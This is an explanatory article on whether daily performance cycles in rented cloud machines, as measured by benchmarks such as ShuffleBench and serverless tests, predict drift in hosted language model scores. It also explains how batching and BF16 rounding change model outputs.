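# Does time-of-day variance in cloud benchmarks predict score drift in hosted AI models?

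## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A benchmark is a fixed task that engineers use to measure a computer system. Many companies and researchers run benchmarks on machines they rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), where several customers often share the same physical hardware. The results vary somewhat from run to run, and in some studies they vary with the hour of the day. AI models such as GPT-6 and Claude also run in shared data centres. Researchers test them by sending questions over the internet and counting the correct answers, and usually assume that the count does not depend on when they ask. But if other customers' work can slow a rented machine at noon, it could conceivably lower a model's test score at noon as well.

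### Speed and correctness

A cloud benchmark measures speed, either as throughput, the amount of work the system finishes per second, or as latency, the time one piece of work takes. In *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?*, Henning, Vogel and colleagues (2025) used ShuffleBench, a program that sorts a continuous stream of data records into groups and processes each group. They sent it a million records per second for 15 minutes, discarded the first three minutes as a warm-up, and averaged the number of records it processed per second over the rest. On their main set-up the average was about 405,000. They then rebuilt the same set-up every few hours for weeks, and the results varied by a few per cent. Because the program and its input stayed the same, they could look for the cause of this variation in the rented machines. One common cause is a "noisy neighbour", another customer's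 software competing for the same hardware. On a slow day, the program takes longer to process the records but still processes them correctly.

A model evaluation measures the share of a set of tasks that the model gets right. Unlike ShuffleBench, a language model answers partly at random. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the later ones, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026), a study that put one physics question to GPT-4o every three hours for about three months, describes a model under fixed settings as a probability distribution over possible answers.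 Each answer is one sample from that distribution. The expected score is the average over infinitely many samples, and any reported score is an estimate of it.

Sampling noise is the scatter that comes only from these random draws. If a test has *n* tasks, the model solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*. For a test of 200 tasks and an expected score of 70%, this is at most 3.2 percentage points. It is often less, because tasks that the model always or never solves add nothing to the sum. For example, if the model always solved 120 of the 200 tasks, never solved 40 and had an even chance on the other 40, the expected score would still be 70% but the standard deviation would be 1.6 points.

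### What the user can fix and what stays hidden

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's machines and that users access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The user chooses the prompt, the model name and a few settings, but doesn't control the hardware or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

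The name matters because providers offer snapshots, named versions whose weights they say are fixed. Older snapshot names carry a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but newer ones often don't. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its 2026 models, lists a single, undated snapshot. The lack of a date doesn't necessarily mean that the weights can change. Anthropic states in *Model IDs and versioning* that each of the undated names it introduced with the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed snapshot. Some earlier Claude models also have short aliases, which move to the newest dated snapshot.

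The temperature setting controls how strongly the random draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, which ought to remove sampling noise. The newest models often no longer allow this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. An evaluator of these models therefore has to accept some sampling noise and reduce it by asking each question more times and averaging the results.

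The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user: the chips, the compiled code, the format in which the machine stores numbers, the software that routes and groups requests, and the default settings. The user sees almost none of it. Anthropic says its promise covers the weights, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and slightly alter what users observe. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a provider can also serve a fixed version with a different hidden prompt, decoding setting or limit on answer length. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) says that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and that no API setting lets a user pin the serving layer.

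Some OpenAI models accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and return a code called the system fingerprint with the answer. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that the code identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration, and that the company's updates may change it a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI promises only that the outputs will mostly be identical.

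A fingerprint also identifies a configuration, and a server in one configuration can be idle or very busy. Users cannot directly observe the load, which is how much work a provider's machines are doing for all users at a given moment. They can time the replies, but a slow reply may come from a busy server, a long answer or a poor connection. They also cannot see the batch, the group of requests, usually from different users, that a server processes together in one pass. The same request may share its batch with few others at a quiet hour and many at a busy hour.

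### Three things that "the score changed" can mean

Suppose an evaluator asks a hosted model 500 questions, four times each, and repeats this every six hours for six days. Each run gives 2,000 answers, so if the score is near 70%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about one point or less. The results below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers.

| Day | 03:00 | 09:00 | 15:00 | 21:00 |
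|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| 6 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

The 03:00 runs on the first three days gave 72.6, 70.8 and 72.9. In this example the expected score at 03:00 was 72 on all three days, so the differences are scatter. The 15:00 run is lower than the 03:00 run every day, by about four points on average, because the expected score falls in the afternoon and recovers overnight. This is a daily cycle, a change in the expected result that repeats every 24 hours, possibly with a different shape at weekends. Between the third day and the fourth, there is a lasting step: all four columns drop by about four points and stay there.

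A score at time *t* is therefore a sum of four terms:

score(*t*) = baseline + cycle(*t*) + step(*t*) + noise(*t*)

From here on, drift means a change over time in the expected score while the user holds the settings fixed. It includes the cycle and the step but not the noise. An evaluator who ran the test only twice, at 03:00 on day 1 and at 15:00 on day 5, would see the score fall by 9.7 points but could not tell that 4 points came from the cycle, 4 from the step and 1.7 from noise. Researchers have often been in roughly that position. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting changes in behaviour without the error analysis needed to separate them from noise.

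Collecting more answers per run reduces the noise but doesn't change the other terms. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that if the expected score moves while an evaluator is collecting answers, a larger sample gives a more precise average for that period. Another evaluator who collects answers over a different period will then get a different average, however many answers each collects.

Steps have more than one source. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes "version drift", where the provider delivers the same model in a different way, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. Google documented a case of product drift on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Neither term refers to time of day, so version drift could follow a daily cycle if a provider changed its delivery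 every afternoon and changed it back every night.

### Three senses of "predicts"

The idea that cloud performance predicts model scores includes three claims, about timing, size and cause. Each can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

The timing claim is that model scores fall at the hours when cloud machines are slow. It can be tested by averaging both series by hour of the day and checking whether their low points coincide. Henning and colleagues chose the data centre for their benchmark, so they could report results in its local time. Users of a hosted model often do not know which data centre answered them, which makes it hard to choose a local time for the scores. Tschisgale and Wulff also note that providers may move requests between regions and that demand from several time zones may shift or flatten the peaks. Comparing weekdays with weekends is a second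 check, because a cycle that follows office work should look different on a Saturday.

A stronger claim is that the score moves by about as much as the cloud result does. Since one is in percentage points and the other in records per second, comparing them requires a common scale. Cloud researchers use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which works well for throughput but has two weaknesses for scores. First, it includes sampling noise. If a test has a mean of 70 and noise alone produces a standard deviation of one point, the coefficient is 1.4% even if the expected score never moves, so one has to remove the noise before comparing. Second, the coefficient depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In relative terms, a fall from 90% to 88% correct lowers the success rate by about 2% and raises the failure rate by 20%. "About as much" therefore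 has no single meaning, and the plainest measure is the percentage-point gap in expected score between the best and worst hours, next to the percentage gap in throughput.

The causal claim is that competition for shared hardware drives both series. Showing that they move at the same hours would not establish this, because many other things follow the working day, including some on the evaluator's side. For example, if an office network dropped more connections in the afternoon and the test software marked missing replies as wrong, the scores would follow a daily cycle that had nothing to do with the provider. As a control, Tschisgale and Wulff propose running a model on a machine that no one else uses to see whether the cycle weakens or disappears.

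If cloud benchmarks predicted the timing of score drift but not its size, an evaluator could still use them to choose a better hour for testing. Correcting a score already taken at a bad hour would require knowing the size of the drift. If the benchmark variance and the score drift had no common cause, there would be little reason to expect a pattern found with one provider to hold for another, or to last after a provider installs new hardware.

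### How load could reach a score

For the causal claim to hold, there must be a path from the provider's load to the model's score:

load → speed, batch or configuration → tokens or finishing times → score

Cloud benchmarks measure how shared hardware affects speed, which is only part of the first link in the path to score drift. The rest of the path can take three routes and has no equivalent in a test like ShuffleBench.

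Speed is the simplest. Under heavy load, a request waits longer and its tokens arrive more slowly. This doesn't affect the score on an ordinary question-and-answer test, where late answers earn full marks. But in an agent benchmark, the model works through many steps in a software environment, often under a time limit, so delays may make it run out of time on a task it would otherwise have finished.

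Load could also affect scores through batching, though less obviously. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. *CoRun* (2026), which presents a system for making model outputs repeatable, explains that the shape of a batch depends partly on when other requests arrive and that a new shape can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. According to *Vosti* (2026), a paper on the same problem, the operator may then be unable to reproduce a request independently of the load under which it first ran. These changes could turn wrong answers into right ones as often as the reverse, which would only add scatter to the scores. A daily cycle would appear only if the changes at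 busy hours raised scores more often than they lowered them, or the reverse.

A provider could lower quality directly by changing the model's configuration. Tschisgale and Wulff list measures that providers may take to keep replies fast under high load, such as shortening the prompt before the model reads it, or sending requests to a quantized copy of the model, which stores its weights with fewer digits. These measures can make answers worse, and a provider that took them at busy hours and dropped them at night would create a daily cycle in quality. A provider could also add machines when demand rises, in which case the load on each machine might hardly change and demand would not affect quality through load.

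## How much do cloud benchmark results vary with the hour?

In the largest study of this question, a program on rented AWS machines ran about 2% slower at noon than in the early morning. Other researchers have found daily differences of up to 15% on some services and none on others. On ordinary rented machines, the hour affects results less than which physical computers the customer gets.

### A dip of 2% at noon

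Henning and colleagues collected the results for the ShuffleBench study between May and November 2024. A scheduled task ran every six hours, and for three weeks every three hours. Each time, it rented ten new virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers), installed the benchmark, ran it three times in a row, saved the results and deleted the machines. This produced 2,366 runs on 789 ten-machine clusters. The fixed start times let the researchers average all the results from the same hour of the day, and the new machines limited how many runs one slow computer could affect.

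About half of the runs used machines with Intel processors in AWS's oldest region, in Virginia. The rest used either Amazon's own Arm-based processors in Virginia or Intel processors in Frankfurt.

In the main set-up the coefficient of variation was 3.7%, and half of all results lay within about 2.4% of the median. The Arm machines varied slightly less (2.9%), as did the Frankfurt ones (3.1%). Less than 0.2% of runs gave extreme results, but the slowest run processed only 235,000 records per second, 42% below the average.

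Throughput in Virginia was lowest around noon local time and highest between 03:00 and 06:00, a difference of 2.15%. Because the confidence intervals for the hours overlapped widely, the researchers also tested each pair of hours. The results from midnight to 06:00 differed significantly from those between 09:00 and 15:00. The researchers don't mention correcting for the 28 comparisons, and without a correction a few chance findings are likely. But the differences between noon and the night hours had p-values below 0.001 and would survive one. Throughput was 2.5% higher on Saturdays than on Wednesdays and showed no trend over the 11 weeks of measurements.

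A gap of 2.15% is small next to the overall scatter. If throughput followed a smooth daily wave with that gap between peak and trough, the wave alone would produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.8%. It would account for roughly 4% of the variance in the Virginia results, so knowing the hour of a run would hardly help to predict its result.

The choice of machines made a clearer difference. In 95% of cases, the median of three runs on one cluster fell between 6.4% below and 5.2% above the overall mean. When each of the three runs used a new cluster, the range narrowed to 4.6% below and 4.5% above. With nine new clusters, it was within 2.8% of the mean.

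In Frankfurt, the benchmark also ran more slowly by day than by night, but the weekly pattern was less similar. Friday was the fastest day there, and speed dropped on Saturday. If office work were the main cause of slow weekdays, Saturdays should have been fast in both places.

Henning and colleagues conclude that engineers looking for differences above 5% need not worry much about when they run a benchmark. For smaller differences, they advise accounting for the hour and weekday, repeating the test and preferably renting new machines each time. They tested only AWS and one type of application, and AWS released a newer generation of machines during the study.

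Henning, Vogel and colleagues also ran the benchmark in Virginia for a week around Black Friday 2024, when online shopping surges, to see how a jump in demand affects results (*Should I Run My Cloud Benchmark on Black Friday?*, 2025). Speed dipped on the Friday, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the day was no slower than an ordinary Friday. The three days before it were 2.3% to 3.3% faster than the same weekdays in the earlier data.

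The researchers suggest that AWS machines may have been faster that November than in the summer, or that AWS may have added capacity ahead of the rush. If AWS added capacity, benchmarks sped up because it expected more demand, although higher demand alone would be expected to slow them down. One week of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion, which lists Black Friday among the "clear effects" on performance.

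### Larger swings in serverless functions

The highest figures come from serverless functions, a service in which a developer uploads a short piece of code and the provider finds a machine to run it each time someone calls it. In *The Night Shift*, Schirmer, Japke and colleagues (2023) called such functions on Google's cloud in Frankfurt every 40 seconds from December 2022 to February 2023. A simple arithmetic function took 106 milliseconds on average between 23:00 and 06:00, and 122 milliseconds between 07:00 and 16:00, an increase of 15%.

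That function had only 128 megabytes of memory. On Google's service, functions with more memory also get more processor capacity, and their results varied less. With 512 megabytes, the same function's results varied by at most 5% over the day. A face-detection function's results varied by about 4%.

Schirmer and colleagues also counted cold starts. If no copy of a function is running when a call arrives, the provider has to start one, and in this study such a call took nine to ten times as long as a "warm" one. The researchers called each function twice in succession, so the second call should have found a running copy. The second call was still a cold start in 3.7% of cases at night, 9.8% during working hours, and 12.3% during working hours on Mondays.

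Cold starts are rare, but they affect the average delay more than slower warm calls do. By a rough calculation from these figures, the extra cold starts during working hours add about 40% to the average time of a second call, while slower warm calls add 15%.

The daily effect seems to be smaller on Lambda, AWS's equivalent service. Schirmer and colleagues cite a one-day study by Lambion and colleagues, in which functions ran 6% faster at night, and a one-week study by Ginzburg and Freedman, who measured daily variations of 1–2%. Because the daily effect differs between providers, the hour of testing can distort a comparison between them. Schirmer and colleagues ran a function that generates web pages on both services every hour for five days. At one midnight the Google version was 52% slower than the AWS version, and at 09:00 it was 6.8 times slower. These were the smallest and largest gaps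 in the five days, so chance probably exaggerated the contrast.

### Studies that found no clear daily pattern

Leitner and Cito (2016), in *Patterns in the Chaos*, ran five benchmarks six times a day for about a month on machines from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. They divided the day into four-hour slots and compared every pair of slots for each combination of provider, region, machine type and benchmark. About 5% of the comparisons were statistically significant, which is more than chance should produce at their strict threshold. But the significant pairs showed no consistent pattern, and Leitner and Cito concluded that the hour had no clear effect.

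Leitner and Cito have good evidence against a daily cycle in pure processor speed on one common Amazon machine type, but very little evidence either way about disk speed. The coefficient of variation for processor speed was below 0.2%, which rules out a cycle of even 1%. For disk speed, it was between 36% and 49%, and each four-hour slot held only about 85 measurements. The difference between two slot averages therefore has a standard error of more than 5%, which would hide a daily cycle of 2%.

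An older study, *Runtime Measurements in the Cloud* (Schad, Dittrich and Quiané-Ruiz, 2010), has the same limitation. The researchers tested Amazon machines twice an hour for a month. On small machines in the United States, the average processor speeds for the 24 hours of the day had a coefficient of variation of 3.1%, and the researchers concluded that the hour did not matter. But individual results varied by 24%, and each hourly average came from 62 results, so chance alone would make the averages vary by about 3%. The data are therefore consistent with either no daily cycle or a cycle of 2%.

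For *A Multi-faceted Analysis of the Performance Variability of Virtual Machines* (2023), Baresi, Dolci and colleagues recorded 28 measures of performance every hour for about a month on machines from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and EGI, a European network of research computing centres. They saw almost no daily patterns in plots of the data. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort data into categories, to guess from the measurements whether it was night, morning, afternoon or evening. One standard method was right 55% of the time for Amazon, 51% for Google, 44% for Microsoft and 30% for EGI, compared with 25% for random guessing.

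The researchers take the classifiers' success as a sign of hidden daily patterns in the machines, but the classifiers may instead have learned the hour from download speeds. The classifiers used all 28 measures, and a couple of these, the speeds of downloads from certain outside servers, followed an obvious daily cycle. The researchers attribute that cycle to the servers, since other downloads didn't show it. The EGI machines, whose slower connections hid the cycle, were also the ones on which the classifiers did little better than chance.

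Their evidence about weekends is weaker still. The same method distinguished weekends from weekdays with 69% to 73% accuracy, which they compare with 50% for random guessing. But always answering "weekday" would be right 71% of the time, because five days in seven are weekdays.

Henning and colleagues mention one early study, by Iosup and colleagues in 2011, that did find daily and yearly patterns. It measured the interfaces of cloud services rather than programs on rented machines.

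| Study | Data from | Service | Difference over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schad and colleagues | 2009–10 | Amazon virtual machines | None found; 2% would be hidden |
| Leitner and Cito | 2014–15 | Virtual machines from four providers | None found; under 1% for some processors |
| Baresi and colleagues | 2020 | Virtual machines from four providers | Few visible; classifiers beat chance |
| Schirmer and colleagues | 2022–23 | Google serverless functions | About 4% to 15% |
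| Henning and colleagues | 2024 | Ten-machine AWS clusters | About 2% |

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the scatter in the early studies came from different hardware under one product name. The processor results of Schad and colleagues formed two bands because Amazon supplied the same product with either an Intel Xeon or a slower AMD Opteron. About a fifth of the results on large machines were in the lower band, at roughly half the speed of the upper one. Among machines with the same processor, the coefficient of variation fell to 1–2%. On the researchers' own computers, which no one else was using, it was 0.1%.

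A customer who gets an Opteron at noon and a Xeon at midnight will see a large difference in benchmark results because of the processor, not the hour. Mixed hardware had become less common by 2014. Leitner and Cito still found it throughout Microsoft's cloud, but in only a few of Amazon's machine types. The reduced hardware variation gave later researchers a better chance of detecting a small daily cycle.

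Other customers on the same physical machine are a more plausible cause of a daily cycle, because their activity can follow the working day. A provider usually reserves processor cores for one customer but lets several share the disk and the network, which is why disk speed varied so much more than processor speed in Leitner and Cito's tests on Amazon. In one test, they rented two machines of the same type and measured disk speed every hour for three days. One disk was almost twice as fast as the other on average.

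The choice of benchmark can therefore matter more than the choice of hour. *Performance Testing in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?* (Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner, 2018) reports very short tests of individual pieces of code on Amazon, Google and Microsoft machines, with coefficients of variation from 0.03% to more than 100%, depending on the test and the machine type. ShuffleBench uses the processor, memory, disk and network together, and each result is an average over 12 minutes. The averaging smooths out brief disturbances, which probably helps explain the benchmark's low variation.

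Neighbours can cause a daily cycle only if they are busier at some hours than at others. In a 2017 paper on the economics of cloud computing, McAfee and co-authors at Microsoft reported that large hourly, daily or weekly swings in use were very rare for individual customers and "non-existent at the datacenter level". If this holds elsewhere, a rented machine's neighbours are about as busy at noon as at midnight, which would fit a difference of only 2%.

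Cold starts also follow demand, but for a different reason. After a call, providers keep a copy of the function running for a while in case another call comes, then remove it to free the machine. Schirmer and colleagues infer from the extra cold starts in working hours that Google removes copies sooner when many customers need the space. Customers who rent a whole virtual machine don't face this problem once it is running, which is one reason serverless functions can show a larger daily effect.

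Variation can also come from the customer's own earlier network use. Uta, Custura and colleagues (2020), in *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?*, worked out how Amazon limited network traffic. Each virtual machine had an allowance for sending data at high speed, which for one common type was 10 gigabits per second. After about ten minutes of continuous sending, the allowance ran out and the speed fell to 1 gigabit per second. The allowance refilled only if the machine sent less, and a full refill took several minutes.

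Under such a rule, test runs are not independent, because earlier runs use up the budget of later ones. Uta and colleagues imitated the rule on 12 computers of their own, where no other customers could interfere. For programs that used the network heavily, the starting budget changed the running time by 25% to 50%. They then repeated a standard set of database queries while reducing the starting budget, as a series of earlier tests would. This affected 80% of the queries, and for most of those the estimated median running time was more than 10% off. Confidence intervals, which normally narrow as researchers add runs, widened instead.

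Interference from neighbours is easier to handle. Uta and colleagues found that it behaves much like random noise, so enough repetitions average it out, although two common benchmarks could need 70 or more to estimate the median to within 1%. Repetition does not remove dependence between runs, so they recommend using new machines for every experiment or, where this is too expensive, pausing between runs and randomising the order of tests.

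Dependent runs could even create what looks like a daily cycle. If a team started a long series of network-heavy tests at 09:00 every day, the machines' network budget would run out at about the same time each morning, and the later tests would be slower whatever other customers were doing. Henning and colleagues avoided this by renting new machines for every time slot, so no slot began with a budget that earlier tests had used up.

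Over longer periods, changes by the provider can matter as much as the hour. In August 2019, Uta and colleagues began to receive some machines with a maximum network speed of 5 gigabits per second instead of 10. They could not tell whether this was a temporary response to congestion or a new policy. In Schirmer and colleagues' data, the typical running time, with the daily cycle removed, rose from 105 milliseconds in December to 128 in February, an increase of about 21%. The shifts in the average all happened at night, which suggests scheduled updates.

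*Cloud Performance Decomposition for Long-Term Performance Engineering* (Debnath, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rise. The researchers analysed daily measurements from July 2020 to June 2021 of 11 serverless functions in a sample flight-booking application on AWS. One function slowed from 450 to 550 milliseconds, although its workload and settings stayed the same. AWS may not have been responsible. The function calls the payment company Stripe, and the researchers think growing traffic there is the more plausible cause.

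They also found weekly, monthly and longer cycles in the 11 functions. Some of these rest on little data. For example, they fitted a 180-day cycle to 301 days of measurements, less than two full cycles. Still, the patterns predicted the following 28 days with an average error of only about 2%. They measured once a day, so they could not look for a cycle within the day.

### What the cloud record would forecast for another shared service

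From these studies alone, one would guess that a hosted model replies a few per cent more slowly during the working day than at night. The slowdown might be larger, perhaps 10% or 15%, if the provider packs many small jobs onto shared machines and starts new copies of the software on demand. A few requests might then take many times longer than usual. If the provider adds machines before a busy period, there might be almost no slowdown, or replies might even be slightly faster.

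The forecaster would not apply an exact figure from one service to another, since even Google's and Amazon's versions of the same product differ. A change from one month to the next would not be good evidence of a cycle either, because a provider's update can shift speed by as much as the time of day does.

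## Can other users' requests change the answer a model gives?

Other users' requests can change a model's answer. A busy server adds numbers in a different order from a quiet one, which changes the rounding errors and may lead the model to answer the same question with different text. When researchers changed only the load on one open model (one whose weights anyone can download), the text changed for 60% of the test questions. But the number of correct answers barely changed, and the measurements so far give no reason to expect this effect alone to lower scores at busy hours.

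### Does demand for models follow the clock?

*BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024), an early record of demand, covers 213 days of requests from an organisation that gave more than 3,000 people access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Chat conversations peaked during working hours and on weekdays. API requests, which made up more than nine in ten of the total, arrived in irregular bursts with no daily rhythm. With so few users, a handful of automated jobs can dominate the traffic, so the pattern may be different on a large service.

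*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform that hosts thousands of models, from April 2025 to April 2026. Total demand rose and fell over the year, but the daily and weekly pattern persisted. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening, Greenwich time, especially on weekdays.

Demand can follow a daily cycle without each machine getting busier, for example if the provider pools requests from several time zones. In *SkyLB*, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined the times of requests in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Load within a single region varied over the day by a factor of between 2.88 and 32.64, but the combined load of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.29. According to *HACO* (2026), customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can already choose a global setting that lets Amazon send each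 request to any of its commercial regions.

A provider can also switch machines on and off as demand changes (autoscaling). *Taming the Chaos* (2025) describes an autoscaling system for a chat service whose traffic is low late at night and climbs steeply in the morning. But Xia and colleagues report that most providers reserve a fixed number of machines for years at a time, because GPUs, the chips that run most language models, are scarce and cheaper to reserve than to rent on demand. At the AWS prices they quote, a machine with eight H100 GPUs costs $37.56 an hour on a three-year reservation and $98.32 on demand. If a provider has a fixed number of machines and does not share load between regions, the load on each machine rises and falls with local demand.

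### From a busier server to a different word

GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, so a busy server uses larger batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, explains how a batch's size can affect each request in it.

Much of a language model's computation is adding up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, there are enough lists to keep every core of the GPU busy, so each core adds up whole lists. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each list among different cores and adds the partial sums at the end. This changes the order in which the GPU adds the numbers.

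The order of addition matters because computers round each result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078, so the computer rounds any result between them to the nearer one.

- If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point of 1.0039, so the result rounds up to 1.0078.
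- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

FP32, a 32-bit format, has steps about 65,000 times finer, and there both orders give the same result.

Rounding differences carry through to the model's logits, the scores that determine each token's probability. Usually one token is far more likely than the others, so a small change has no visible effect. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, however, two tokens were close. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

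A shift as large as three percentage points may come from a single rounding step. The probabilities in the first run imply that the two logits were 0.125 apart (the natural logarithm of 49.75/43.91). Between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 numbers are also exactly 0.125 apart. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, recorded a similar flip, in which one logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 and a different token took the lead.

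The same rounding step has much less effect when the model is confident. If only two tokens are in contention and one has probability *p*, a small change in the gap between their logits changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. A change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about three percentage points, but one of 99% by only about 0.1 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by running questions 50 times alongside other requests. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 100% hardly changed. The results were similar on four types of chip and for models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model).

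A model rarely scores its top two candidate tokens almost equally, but a long answer contains many token choices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other in about 1% of 2.6 million token choices by three small models. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer contains about ten choices that a single rounding step could reverse.

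### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference alone would not affect a score.

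The researchers then replaced the code for the sums with batch-invariant code, which adds each list in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts were identical. This also shows that the GPU gave the same result whenever it performed the same additions in the same order. However, Qi and colleagues found that on one type of GPU, a standard piece of code gave varying results even for a request that ran alone, so some variation can occur without other users.

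The text a model generates can change even if the maximum batch size stays the same, because the other requests in the batch differ. Cooper and colleagues kept this limit at 32 and compared repeated runs on the same type of GPU. Between 6% and 25% of the texts differed in 10 of their 12 combinations of model and test, and none differed in the other two. Qi and colleagues found that changing the layout of the batch altered two of 188 function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software.

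Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving mathematics and programming problems to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. They used greedy decoding and ran each test in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

The score that varied most was that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. Its standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.6 points in BF16, and the two ordinary models had less than 2. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and 9.15 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviations were between 0.8 and 1.6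 points in BF16 and at most 0.23 in FP32.

These figures include differences between GPUs, which are unrelated to load. But changing only the batch size also clearly affected the scores. For the DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 3.3 to 13.5 points, depending on the hardware. On MATH500, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.6 points.

It is less clear whether large batches cause more variation than small ones. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities differed slightly less between hardware configurations when batches were larger. For the DeepSeek model on MATH500, the average standard deviation of these probabilities fell from 0.38 percentage points with batches of 8 to 0.34 with batches of 32. The standard deviation of the scores showed no consistent trend, rising from 7.2 to 12.6 points on AIME'24 but falling from 1.8 to 0.8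 on easy programming problems. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, but they changed the other requests rather than the hardware, so both findings may be right. If variation depends on batch size, scores could be more scattered at some hours than at others without being lower on average.

### The effect when the model samples at random

Many of the newest hosted models don't allow greedy decoding, so results for random sampling matter more to people evaluating them. Yuan and colleagues repeated the two mathematics tests with random sampling in six configurations, using three batch sizes on either two or four GPUs. Each model attempted every MATH500 problem four times and every AIME'24 problem 16 or 64 times. In BF16, the standard deviations of the average scores across the six configurations were 0.3 to 0.6 points on MATH500. On AIME'24, they were 0.6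 to 1.7 points with 16 attempts and 0.2 to 0.9 points with 64.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this scatter largely to rounding. Every configuration seems to have used the same random draws, because one model scored exactly the same in all six AIME'24 runs in FP32. Without rounding differences, the other scores should also have matched. But the scatter was never larger than sampling noise alone can produce. For example, a model that gets 91% of 2,000 answers right can have a standard deviation of up to 0.64 points from sampling alone, and the DeepSeek model's was 0.32.

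A hosted model normally makes new random draws for every request, so batching may add no scatter to its score. Suppose a model has a 68% chance of answering a question correctly in half of all batches and a 72% chance in the other half, which averages to 70%. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the score is exactly as scattered as if the chance were always 70%, provided the batches vary independently from one answer to the next. Batching adds scatter only if it moves many answers in the same direction together.

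### Why providers may not use batch-invariant code

Batch-invariant code would remove the effect, but it has been slow. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs reproducible output also slows down everyone else's. When one such request joined ten ordinary ones, the server had to use the slower code for the whole batch, and its output per second fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly use batch-invariant code for debugging and not for live services.

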